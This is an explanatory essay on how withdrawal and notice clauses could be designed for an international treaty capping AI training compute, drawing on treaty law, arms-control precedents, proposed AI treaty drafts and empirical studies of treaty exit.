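# Designing withdrawal clauses for an international AI treaty

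## What is a withdrawal clause, and what applies if a treaty has none?

A withdrawal clause sets out when and how a member state may lawfully leave a treaty. It usually specifies how much notice the state must give and to whom, and sometimes whether it must give reasons. The clause raises an unusual problem for a treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI). If a state lawfully announces that it will leave in twelve months, its rivals must still keep all their promises to it during that time. They have those twelve months to decide whether to bargain with it or prepare to race it to develop AI.

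This section uses a simplified version of the model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to the race toward AI far smarter than humans. The treaty has a compute cap, which limits the calculations used to train an AI system to 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Inspectors would have to approve and monitor any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The cap is low enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. States would also have to move their AI chips into monitored facilities, a duty that in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The treaty needs both the United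 States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

No such treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for one did not yet exist. As of December 2026, no binding agreement between the United States and China limits AI development in either country.

How much a departure matters depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to build what the treaty forbids once it stops observing the limits. If breakout takes years, a few months' warning gives the other states plenty of time to respond. If breakout takes less time than the notice period, a state that cheats after giving notice could finish before it has formally left.

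### Leaving, ending and suspending

A state withdraws from a treaty when it lawfully and unilaterally ends its own membership. Many treaties call this "denunciation", and *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) treats the two words as interchangeable. Termination ends the treaty for all its parties. Withdrawal from a two-party treaty also terminates it, but a treaty with more parties normally continues among the rest.

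A treaty normally stays in force among the remaining parties when one state withdraws, which is awkward for an AI treaty. If a hundred states joined and China then left, the other ninety-nine would still be legally bound to one another, including the United States, which would be unlikely to have joined without China. Treaties that cannot take effect until certain states have joined may be an exception. Helfer cites a commentary according to which such a treaty would presumably end if one of those states later withdrew. Drafters who make American and Chinese membership a condition of entry into force may therefore also, perhaps unintentionally, allow either country to end the treaty by leaving.

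A state that suspends a treaty stops performing its duties under it but remains a party. During the suspension, the parties must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption, and training a system the treaty forbids would arguably be such an act. A state that has withdrawn does not have this obligation.

The notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it is leaving and the date its duties under the treaty end. A waiting period is a period after the treaty takes effect during which no state may give notice.

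### Why lawful exit is harder to answer than cheating

A state that trains a forbidden system while still a member is in breach. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties are made, applied and ended, sets out the other members' rights. After a material breach of a multilateral treaty, the other parties can unanimously suspend or end it. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", as a cap on AI training appears to be, any innocent party can suspend its own duties.

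Lawful notice triggers none of this. If the United States gave notice and China responded the next week by starting a prohibited training run, China would be the one in breach.

Helfer explains that an exit attempt has no effect if it does not meet the legal conditions. The state remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing. Under Article 60, a repudiation that the Convention does not permit is also a material breach. The rivals' legal options therefore depend on whether the exit was valid, which is easy to settle when the treaty has a clear withdrawal clause and can be very hard when it has none.

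### The default rules

Treaties without exit clauses are common. Helfer reports a 2010 study of 142 randomly chosen agreements, of which 60 per cent had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. (Most of the sample was bilateral, so the figures may say less about large multilateral treaties.)

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw from a treaty either by following the treaty's own terms or, at any time, with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no terms on withdrawal, Article 56 adds a presumption against it. A state can overcome that presumption only by establishing that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

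Sir Humphrey Waldock, the British jurist who prepared the draft rules for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, preferred a longer notice period to a shorter one because it protected the other parties and kept relations reasonably stable. At the conference that adopted the Convention, the British delegate Sir Francis Vallat said that a year left time for discussion and negotiation. The twelve-month period was not based on how fast anyone could build a weapon. Under Article 68, a state can revoke its notice any time before it takes effect. A state can therefore give notice as a bargaining move, and rivals who treat the notice as final may start a race that the departing state was still willing to avoid.

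Under Article 70, the state's duties continue in full until the exit date and then stop. Rights and legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty before that date survive, as does responsibility for earlier violations. For example, after Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights in 1999, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its jurisdiction over acts the state had committed before the exit date. Helfer argues that these rules discourage a state from quitting and then immediately breaking its promises.

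For an AI treaty, that deterrent seems weak. Article 70 would preserve a claim against a state that trained a forbidden model during its notice period, but the claim would not remove the model. A state that waited until after its exit to train the model would owe nothing under the treaty. The treaty's own text would have to create any duty to keep chips under inspection after exit.

A state might also invoke Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances. The change must be one the parties did not foresee, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Rapid progress in AI would be unlikely to qualify, since states would sign an AI treaty because they foresaw it.

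### North Korea's attempt to leave a treaty with no exit clause

The clearest test of these rules came in 1997, when North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. On 21 August, a UN human rights sub-commission adopted a resolution critical of North Korea. Two days later, North Korea's foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, wrote to the Secretary-General to announce the withdrawal. Kim called it an act of self-defence and denied that any international rule or procedure could restrict it. According to Evatt, in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, no state had tried to withdraw since the Covenant took effect in 1976.

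The United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997) contains the UN's legal reply. North Korea had never joined the Vienna Convention, but the UN lawyers applied Article 56 as a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. (Helfer regards the customary status of these exit rules as an open question.) The lawyers first looked for an intention to allow exit. The Covenant's negotiators had apparently never discussed it, but they had put a denunciation clause in the Optional Protocol they negotiated alongside, and the 1965 convention on racial discrimination had one too. The lawyers inferred that the omission from the Covenant was deliberate. They also found nothing temporary about the nature of the treaty, and concluded that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed.

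The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, agreed that withdrawal was impossible. Its *CCPR General Comment No. 26* (1997) adds a reason: the rights in the Covenant belong to the people living in a state's territory, and a government cannot sign them away. Denmark formally told the Secretary-General that it did not consent to North Korea's withdrawal. North Korea repeated its position that autumn, but in 2000 it submitted an overdue report under the Covenant, and the next year it took part in the Committee's examination of it.

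Only part of this reasoning applies to an AI treaty. Limits on training runs are promises between governments, so the point about rights belonging to the people does not carry over. The argument from omission applies with some force, because drafters would know that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both included withdrawal clauses. If they left one out, lawyers would assume the omission was deliberate.

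The outcome is less reassuring than the legal reasoning, because staying in the Covenant meant only some reports and some embarrassment for North Korea. A government that believed its survival was at stake would have far more reason to ignore a UN legal opinion.

### Does a disarmament treaty imply a right to leave?

An AI treaty of this kind resembles a disarmament treaty more than a human rights treaty, and the Convention's drafters left the law on leaving disarmament treaties unsettled. Waldock's 1963 draft let a state leave an alliance or a trade treaty on twelve months' notice even if the text had no exit clause. It listed "a treaty of disarmament" with peace treaties and boundary settlements, which would continue indefinitely. Waldock presumed that the parties to such treaties wanted a permanent arrangement. He noted that states trying to leave them had almost always pleaded error,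 coercion or changed circumstances, which implied that they could not simply give notice.

Waldock's colleagues debated the draft on 29 May 1963. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 689th meeting* (1963) shows no one discussing disarmament treaties by name, but members disagreed about security treaties. Milan Bartoš thought unilateral exit was especially serious where the security of states and the maintenance of peace were at stake. Mustafa Yasseen, thinking mainly of alliances, took nearly the opposite view, that a state should be able to end a treaty involving its vital interests even if the text did not provide for it. Radhabinod Pal wanted to keep "the front door open a little", arguing that states that felt trapped would find a back door.

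Manfred Lachs objected to free exit because some treaties benefit one party at once and the other only much later. The first party could collect its benefit and leave when its own obligations came due. Similarly, a country that was behind in AI might use a pause to build up its chip industry and withdraw once it had caught up.

Most members disliked Waldock's approach, and the Commission dropped the lists. When the International Law Commission (1966) considered governments' comments on a later version, the Netherlands argued that negotiators who leave out exit almost always do so because they disagree about it or find it politically awkward, rather than because they forget. The United States wanted to allow exit only where the parties clearly intended to permit it.

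Under the Commission's final draft, the right to withdraw from a treaty without a withdrawal clause depended entirely on the parties' intention. Britain proposed adding the character of the treaty as a separate ground, with "intrinsically temporary" treaties in mind. The proposal passed by 26 votes to 25, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, *59th meeting of the Committee of the Whole*, 1968). Article 56 therefore refers to the nature of the treaty, but the Convention does not list which treaties qualify.

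The history is evidence against an implied right to leave a disarmament treaty, though Waldock's list comes from a discarded draft and is not law. For an AI treaty, the question could be argued either way. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades. A state that wanted to leave could argue that a postponement is temporary by nature, so Article 56 permits withdrawal. Its rivals could cite another paragraph of Waldock's draft, under which a treaty with a purpose of limited duration stays in force until that purpose no longer applies, and no party can withdraw by notice before then. The rivals seem to have the stronger argument, but nobody should want to have this dispute during a crisis.

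A dispute over withdrawal could also take a long time to settle. If another party objects to a withdrawal under the Convention's rules, the two sides must first seek a solution by peaceful means. Either side can start the Convention's conciliation procedure only after twelve months without a solution, and the notice period might be over by then. The Institute of International Law, an association of jurists, recommended in 1967 that states which intend to allow withdrawal should include the right, and the conditions for using it, in the treaty.

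## What exit terms do existing treaties and AI treaty drafts contain?

Most arms control treaties let a state leave on three or six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. This provision, called a supreme-interests clause, is self-judging, meaning that the departing state alone decides whether the condition is met. Treaties on other subjects usually do not require a state to give a reason for leaving.

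This section compares five AI texts with fifteen existing treaties. Only one of the five, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, is an actual treaty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. They also propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would have to pause work on a model if public AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a global compute cap in 2023. Scher and colleagues wrote the MIRI draft agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar compute cap and asks how states should relax or leave it.

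In the table, "supreme interests" means the treaty has a supreme-interests clause, and "statement" means the notice must describe the extraordinary events. A depositary is the government or official that keeps a treaty's records and receives formal notices.

| Treaty or draft | Duration | Notice | Waiting period | Reasons required | Who is notified | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
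| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), on nuclear tests other than underground | Unlimited | 3 months | None | Supreme interests | All other parties | None |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Not stated | 1 year | 1 year | None | Depositary governments | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, NPT (1968) | 25 years at first; indefinite since 1995 | 3 months | None | Supreme interests; statement | All other parties; UN Security Council | None |
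| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | None | Supreme interests; statement | All other parties; Security Council | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972), US–Soviet | Unlimited | 6 months | None | Supreme interests; statement | The other party | None |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), US–Soviet | Unlimited | 6 months | None | Supreme interests; statement | The other party | None |
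| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty (1990) | Unlimited | 150 days | None | Supreme interests; statement | Depositary; all other parties | Conference within 21 days; a rival's build-up of arms outside the limits is a named ground |
| START I (1991), on US and Soviet long-range nuclear arms | 15 years, extendable by 5 at a time | 6 months | None | Supreme interests; statement | The other party | None |
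| Open Skies Treaty (1992), on observation flights | Unlimited | 6 months | None | None | A depositary; all other parties | Conference 30 to 60 days after notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Unlimited | 90 days | None | Supreme interests; statement | All other parties; the treaty's Executive Council; depositary; Security Council | Duties under other international law continue |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, CTBT (1996) | Unlimited | 6 months | None | Supreme interests; statement | All other parties; the treaty's Executive Council; depositary; Security Council | None |
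| Ottawa landmine convention (1997) | Unlimited | 6 months | None | Full explanation | All other parties; depositary; Security Council | Armed conflict delays exit |
| New START (2010), US–Russian successor to START I | 10 years, extendable by up to 5 | 3 months | None | Supreme interests; statement | The other party | None |
| Paris Agreement (2015), on climate | Not stated | 1 year | 3 years | None | Depositary | Leaving the 1992 UN climate convention counts as leaving |
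| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | None | Supreme interests; statement | Depositary | Armed conflict delays exit |
| **AI texts** | | | | | | |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Not stated | 3 months, then until the first of the next month | None | None | Secretary General of the Council of Europe | None |
| Miotti and Wasil's compute-cap treaty (2023) | Silent | 6 months | None | Supreme interests; statement | Depositary (UN Secretary-General) | None |
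| Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Unlimited | 12 months | None | Supreme interests | The treaty's technical body | The state gives up its large chip clusters and remains open to enforcement |
| Finke's proposal (2026) | 5 years, extendable by 2 | 4 months | Silent | Extraordinary events | Silent | A new organization proposes conditions for relaxing the cap |

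The ABM and INF treaties ended after the United States withdrew, and START I and New START expired. The CTBT has never taken effect because 44 named states, including the United States and China, must ratify it first.

### Three, six or twelve months

Five of the fifteen treaties have a notice period of three months or 90 days: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the NPT, the two conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and New START. Six have six months, and the CFE Treaty falls in between at 150 days. Only the Outer Space Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the nuclear ban treaty require a year. (The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, at two years, was stricter than any of them.)

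Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six months listed in Finke's appendix. The error is significant for anyone designing an AI treaty, because the NPT is the best-known attempt to stop the spread of a dangerous technology and its members get half the warning the appendix suggests.

The danger of a weapon poorly predicts how much notice a state must give to leave a treaty. Leaving the Paris Agreement requires four times as much notice as leaving the NPT. The treaty's date is a somewhat better predictor. The multilateral arms treaties of 1963 to 1972 require three months' notice, except for the Outer Space Treaty. Most of those from the 1990s require six months, and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017 requires twelve. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not fit this trend, and New START reversed it by halving the six months required by earlier agreements between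 Washington and Moscow. Negotiators presumably weighed their worry about being stuck in a treaty against their worry that another state would leave suddenly, but fifteen treaties are too few to show how.

Five of the fifteen have at some time bound both the United States and China, the two states an AI treaty most needs. Three, the NPT and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, require about three months' notice and have a supreme-interests clause. The other two, the Outer Space Treaty and the Paris Agreement, require a year's notice but no reason. The MIRI draft combines a year's notice with a supreme-interests clause. Among the fifteen, only the nuclear ban treaty does the same, and Finke notes that no nuclear-armed state has signed it. The United States and China might accept this combination for AI, but they have not done so in any of these treaties.

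### Reasons and recipients

Eleven of the fifteen treaties have a supreme-interests clause. The four without one are the Outer Space Treaty, Open Skies, the Ottawa convention and the Paris Agreement. Open Skies put no limits on weapons, and the Paris Agreement is not a security treaty. The Outer Space Treaty bars nuclear weapons from orbit but is mostly about the peaceful use of space. The Ottawa convention bans a weapon, and a state leaving it must fully explain its reasons but need not claim that its supreme interests are in danger.

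Of the eleven treaties with a supreme-interests clause, all but the oldest, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, require the departing state to describe the events behind its decision. This requirement is unusual among treaties generally. Helfer finds that the large majority of exit clauses require no justification, and that a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs naming the date of departure.

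The CFE Treaty, which capped tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other equipment, also named one event that would justify withdrawal. A member could leave if another member built up arms of these kinds that the limits did not cover and so threatened the balance of forces. An AI treaty could include a similar exit term for a buildup of computing capacity that its cap does not cover.

Five of the treaties require a withdrawing state to notify the UN Security Council: the NPT, the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, the CTBT and the Ottawa convention. None of the AI texts requires this.

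### Waiting periods, delays and duration

Only the Outer Space Treaty and the Paris Agreement have a waiting period. A founding member could not leave the Paris Agreement until four years after it took effect, so the American withdrawal that President Trump announced in June 2017 became final only in November 2020.

None of the treaties with a supreme-interests clause has a waiting period before members can give notice of withdrawal. The two would be hard to combine, since the clause is for emergencies and a waiting period would delay a state's exit during one. The AI texts have no waiting period either, so under the MIRI draft a state could give notice the day after the treaty took effect, while other members were still moving their chips into monitored facilities.

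Some treaties allow exit only at fixed intervals. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, identified this type of clause in UN and other drafting guides. Many International Labour Organization conventions, for example, allow exit only during a one-year window every ten years. None of the fifteen treaties limits exit this way.

Other terms take effect once a state has given notice. Under the CFE and Open Skies treaties, the members must meet to discuss the withdrawal. Under the Ottawa convention and the nuclear ban treaty, a state at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. This is the only condition in the fifteen treaties that can postpone an exit date. The MIRI draft has no such condition. A departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, but it can leave on schedule even if the inspectors are not satisfied.

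Ten of the fifteen treaties expressly have unlimited duration, and the Outer Space Treaty and Paris Agreement give no end date. START I and New START had fixed terms. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, which its members later extended indefinitely. Such a large share of treaties without an end date is also unusual. Helfer reports that Barbara Koremenos found a finite duration in two-thirds of a random sample of 146 treaties. The share was nearly 80 per cent for economic agreements and 44 per cent for human rights agreements.

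Finke also looked for treaties that define when their purpose has been achieved and end at that point, but found none among the agreements surveyed. The exit terms in those agreements mainly cover a state that wants to leave while the original problem remains.

### How common are exit clauses and withdrawals?

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, drew the random sample of 142 agreements mentioned earlier from the UN's published treaty series. Sixty per cent of the agreements had an exit clause, but most of the security agreements did not, whereas all fifteen treaties compared here have one. These findings are compatible because the fifteen are a selection of prominent treaties, while a random sample gives a minor bilateral arrangement the same weight as the NPT.

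The estimates also vary considerably between samples. In an earlier survey cited by Helfer, Kelvin Widdows found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent of the treaties registered with the UN between 1967 and 1971.

Finke proposes a notice period of four months and uses the same data to judge it. Four months is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements from Koremenos and Nau's study, presumably the ones with exit clauses, so roughly seven in ten have a longer period. The NPT's three-month period is shorter than Finke's proposal. Helfer likewise reports that the most common periods are twelve and six months.

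The sample is mostly bilateral, so it provides little evidence about an AI treaty with many members. Bilateral treaties provide no evidence on whether the remaining members stay or also leave after one withdraws, or on whether it helps to notify an outside body or call a conference of members.

Helfer's count of actual withdrawals avoids this problem by leaving out bilateral treaties. Helfer found 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average.

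Helfer's 2012 chapter reports a total of 1,546 withdrawals "from 5,416 multilateral agreements", but the two figures cover different sets of treaties. The withdrawals include exits from treaties dating back to 1900, whereas the 5,416 are only the treaties concluded after 1945. States had withdrawn from 191 of those, or 3.5 per cent, so a few treaties account for many of the exits. Older treaties are also more likely to have lost a member. Of the 265 concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 per cent had lost at least one.

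Helfer's count both overstates and understates how often states abandon treaties. It includes some formalities, as when a state joins a revised treaty and automatically leaves the old one. But it excludes threats to leave, notices that states later revoked, exits from treaties without an exit clause, and exits from bilateral treaties, such as the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

The figure of 3.5 per cent is probably far too low for a treaty that constrains major powers. States have used the exit clauses of seven of the fifteen treaties compared here: the NPT, ABM, INF, CFE, Open Skies, Ottawa and Paris, though many governments dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. That share is inflated, because a dramatic withdrawal helps make a treaty well known. Even so, the drafters of an AI treaty should expect a state to use the exit clause eventually.

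### The AI texts in detail

The Council of Europe convention is the easiest of the AI texts to leave. A member can denounce it at any time without giving a reason. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month notice period, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. But the convention is a weak precedent for a compute cap, because it does not limit how powerful an AI system may be and its members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so a government worried about a military rival would have little reason to leave.

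Miotti and Wasil's clause closely follows the NPT's, with two main changes. It requires six months' notice instead of three, and the withdrawing member notifies the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, instead of the other members and the Security Council. Leaving out the Security Council may be an oversight, since the same draft requires members to report to the Council any suspected development of highly dangerous AI.

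Their draft has no clause on duration. Members would review the cap, initially 10^24 FLOP, at least once a year, and a future international agency could lift the cap given compelling evidence that the agency could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Neither American nor Chinese membership is a condition for it to take effect, so nobody could easily argue that the treaty ends if either country leaves.

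Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty as precedents. The MIRI draft's supreme-interests wording is nearly identical to the Chemical Weapons Convention's, and its twelve-month notice period matches the Outer Space Treaty's. Scher and colleagues chose that length to leave ample time to remove or disable the departing state's chips.

The MIRI draft requires less disclosure than most arms control treaties. A departing state notifies only the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspection agency, and need not describe the extraordinary events behind its withdrawal. The agency must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so those two would learn of the notice at once. The draft does not specify when the other members would learn of it, or whether anyone would be told why the state was leaving. Requiring a statement of the extraordinary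 events, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would ensure that the state gives its reasons and would add almost no burden.

Finke's proposal is a set of recommendations, not a treaty text. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A single state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke does not specify whom the state must notify or whether it could give notice from the first day.

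The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is also only a list of provisions, covering a compute threshold, audits of models and developers, reporting by cloud companies and verification. None of them addresses duration or withdrawal. If states signed a treaty with that gap, the Vienna Convention's presumption against withdrawal would apply. Scholefield and colleagues do not argue for that result, and write that the precise provisions depend on further research.

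## Why allow withdrawal at all, and could temporary relief replace it?

The usual argument for an exit clause is that it works as insurance. A government cannot know whether a treaty will still suit it in five years, so it will sign more readily if it can get out of a bad bargain. The international lawyer Richard Bilder developed this view in a 1981 book on the risks of treaty-making. Helfer builds on it in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, arguing that, other things being equal, an exit clause brings in more states and lets them agree to deeper commitments.

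Every member can use the withdrawal clause, and a state that expects its partners to quit when compliance becomes burdensome has less reason to invest in complying itself. According to Helfer, exit terms that are too easy encourage self-serving withdrawals, while terms that are too strict keep states out or lead them to violate the treaty when it becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

### The trade-off in numbers

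Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI treaty is worth 10 to a state if things go as planned. There is a 10 per cent chance that the state instead loses 120, perhaps because a country outside the treaty starts building the forbidden system while the members keep to the ban. The expected value of joining is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3, so the state stays out.

With an exit clause, the state might limit the loss to 40 by leaving once it sees trouble coming. The expected value of joining is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so the state joins when it otherwise would not.

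But its rival can use the clause too. Suppose the rival might leave opportunistically, when it is ready to race and the others are not, and that the first state would then lose 100. A 5 per cent chance of that cancels the whole gain of 5. If the state thinks the chance is higher, it will refuse to join after all.

A longer notice period makes withdrawal less useful as insurance but makes the promises more reliable. Suppose it raises the state's own capped loss from 40 to 60, because the state must wait longer before it can respond, but cuts the damage from a rival's exit from 100 to 40, because there is more time to prepare. Before counting the risk of the rival's exit, joining is now worth 3 instead of 5, but the state can tolerate a 7.5 per cent chance of an opportunistic exit instead of 5 per cent. With these numbers, the longer period is better whenever that chance exceeds about 3.3 per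 cent. A state should therefore want short notice if it mainly fears being trapped and long notice if it mainly fears its rival.

The first calculation assumes that the state would obey the treaty even at a loss of 120, but a real government would probably break it before then. If breaking it limited the loss to 60, counting sanctions and lost trust, the treaty without an exit clause would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, and the state would join anyway. The exit clause would then add only 2. An exit clause is therefore worth more when a state would lose more by breaking the treaty. The drafters of an AI treaty want that loss to be as large as possible, and the better their inspections and penalties, the more a state will want a lawful way out.

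### How negotiators choose exit terms

Negotiators seem to make a rough version of this calculation. Helfer reports that Koremenos and Nau found that notice periods tend to be longer in treaties with an enforcement problem, where each member would gain by cheating while the others comply. They also found that treaties tend to have longer waiting periods when there is a commitment problem, where a government wants to stop itself or its successors from changing course.

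An AI treaty has a severe enforcement problem, since the first state to build a forbidden system might gain a decisive advantage. It probably has a commitment problem too, because a government that favours a pause can lose the next election. This theory therefore implies that an AI treaty should have both long notice and a waiting period. But arms control treaties also have enforcement problems, and most of those compared earlier let a state leave after three to six months' notice, with no waiting period. Perhaps when a state's survival is at stake, the fear of being trapped grows even faster than the fear of a rival. In any case, the finding describes what negotiators chose and is not evidence that long notice held any treaty together.

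There is also some doubt about how carefully states choose these terms. Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016) argues that states design them rationally to fit the problem at hand, rather than follow a template. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, found evidence of habit. A state that had signed four environmental agreements with a given notice period had about twice the odds of signing another like them, compared with a state that had signed only one. Peacock and colleagues suggest that government experts prefer familiar terms, even when better ones exist. They expect this preference to be weaker where the stakes are high, so it may matter little for AI. Still, existing notice periods could partly reflect what lawyers were used to, which is a reason not to copy them without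 thinking.

Exit terms bind both sides, so a state that wants to hold its partner to a treaty must give up some of its own freedom. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) examined 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors against unfair treatment by the host government. Democracies that export capital want to lock in the host country but keep their own freedom to change policy. The paper found that they agreed to longer commitments when the host was less democratic, and so presumably harder to trust. The United States and China would each face the same trade-off in an AI treaty, although neither could dictate terms as a capital exporter often can.

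### Do exit terms affect who joins?

Peacock and colleagues conducted one of the few direct tests of the insurance argument. They collected 619 multilateral environmental agreements and modelled which ones each state signed between 2004 and 2014. Their model accounts for the tendency of popular treaties to attract more members, and controls for subject matter, the strictness of the obligations and several other features. About 34 per cent of the agreements require exactly twelve months' notice of withdrawal, and the model uses these as the baseline. Just over a quarter require less. About 36 per cent specify no notice period, which may rule out withdrawal.

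Agreements with no notice period had roughly half the baseline odds of gaining a signature, which fits the idea that states want a clear way out. But agreements with less than twelve months' notice had only about one-sixth of the baseline odds. States that cared only about their own freedom to leave should have found short notice most attractive, so the pattern makes more sense if they also worry about other members leaving suddenly.

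The most striking result, for agreements with more than twelve months' notice, is also the weakest. These agreements had over ten times the baseline odds of gaining a signature in one version of the model and 7.6 times in another, but they make up only about 2 per cent of the agreements, or around a dozen treaties. When Peacock and colleagues ran the model on data from 1994 to 2004, long notice went with fewer signatures. They infer that the effect changed over time, but with so few treaties, the change could just as well come from other features of those particular agreements.

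Environmental treaties are also an easier case than an AI treaty would be, because a state that quits a fisheries agreement may catch more fish but does not gain a permanent military advantage over those who stay. The results lend some support to an exit clause with at least a year's notice, but they provide little evidence about whether the United States or China would refuse an AI treaty without one.

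### What a lawful exit costs the state that leaves

If leaving a treaty damages a state's relations with other countries, this gives the treaty some protection against opportunistic exits, even without a clause designed to deter them. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, measured this damage by examining whether, after a state left a treaty, the remaining members became less likely to join other treaties to which it belonged.

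Schmidt used UN records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. States left these treaties unilaterally 572 times, and the main analysis covers the 222 cases in which no other state had already left. Schmidt used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how behaviour changed among the remaining members and among similar countries outside the treaty. The two groups were matched on factors including their trade and previous cooperation with the departing state.

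Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the departing state than the comparison suggested they would have. For an average treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. There was also no drop before the exit, although one would expect a drop if relations had already been souring. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention.

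This is hard to explain if, as is commonly thought, a state that abandons a treaty gets a general reputation for unreliability. Everyone can see the withdrawal, but apparently only the partners left behind react. Schmidt argues that they react because they experience the withdrawal as a broken promise, even though it is lawful. For example, when France withdrew from the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, the other members were angry and tried to punish it, although they had known it intended to leave.

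Leaving an AI treaty could do more damage to a state's future agreements if most countries had joined, because the state would have let down almost every potential partner. But a government that thought it could build superintelligence first would not give up the attempt to avoid losing 8 per cent of its future treaties. The estimate may also be a poor guide to arms control, since only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The UN records do not give reasons for leaving, so Schmidt could not test whether members forgive a state that left because it was in real danger.

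### The case for leaving out the exit clause

The simplest way to prevent opportunistic exits is to provide no right to leave. The founders of the United Nations did this in 1945 by leaving a withdrawal clause out of the UN Charter. In the decade before the Second World War, Germany, Italy and Japan had all left the League of Nations, which spared them even the mild sanctions the League tried to impose. Helfer cites these departures as part of the reason for the omission.

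An exit clause also gives members leverage, because they can threaten to leave. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and stopped funding them. It rejoined both after pressing them to change. An AI treaty would depend on American and Chinese membership, so either country could keep threatening to withdraw, without ever doing so, to get weaker inspections or special treatment.

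Finke's proposal includes a withdrawal clause mainly in case a country outside the treaty catches up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would omit the clause. In that case, Finke sees more to learn from the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and from the controversies over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

The Washington treaty had a withdrawal clause, which barred exit for about fourteen years and then required two years' notice. Its record might support making exit slow, but it cannot show that a treaty works better with no exit.

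Besides worrying about countries outside the treaty, a state might want to leave because it suspects another member of cheating or decides that it overestimated the danger of AI. Finke expects governments to change their views on AI faster than their views in other policy areas, and warns that a treaty that preserves too little sovereignty makes violations more likely. That warning would apply even if every country capable of building frontier AI had joined.

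Omitting a withdrawal clause is less drastic in Finke's proposal because the treaty's five-year term would bind a state for five years at most, unless it agreed to an extension. The MIRI draft has no end date, so deleting its exit clause would require a far greater commitment from governments. Negotiators rarely seek such a commitment. In a random sample of international agreements, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found only 13, or about 6 per cent, that had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration.

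A state that wants to leave a treaty but cannot do so lawfully can still cheat. Open withdrawal, unlike cheating, gives other states a warning. Helfer points out that states can often evade treaty duties in secret, so a state that announces its departure and accepts the scrutiny that follows is showing some respect for the rules. In an AI treaty, the warning could matter more than the respect, because rivals who receive notice know to prepare, whereas rivals of a secret violator might not learn of the violation until the forbidden system was finished.

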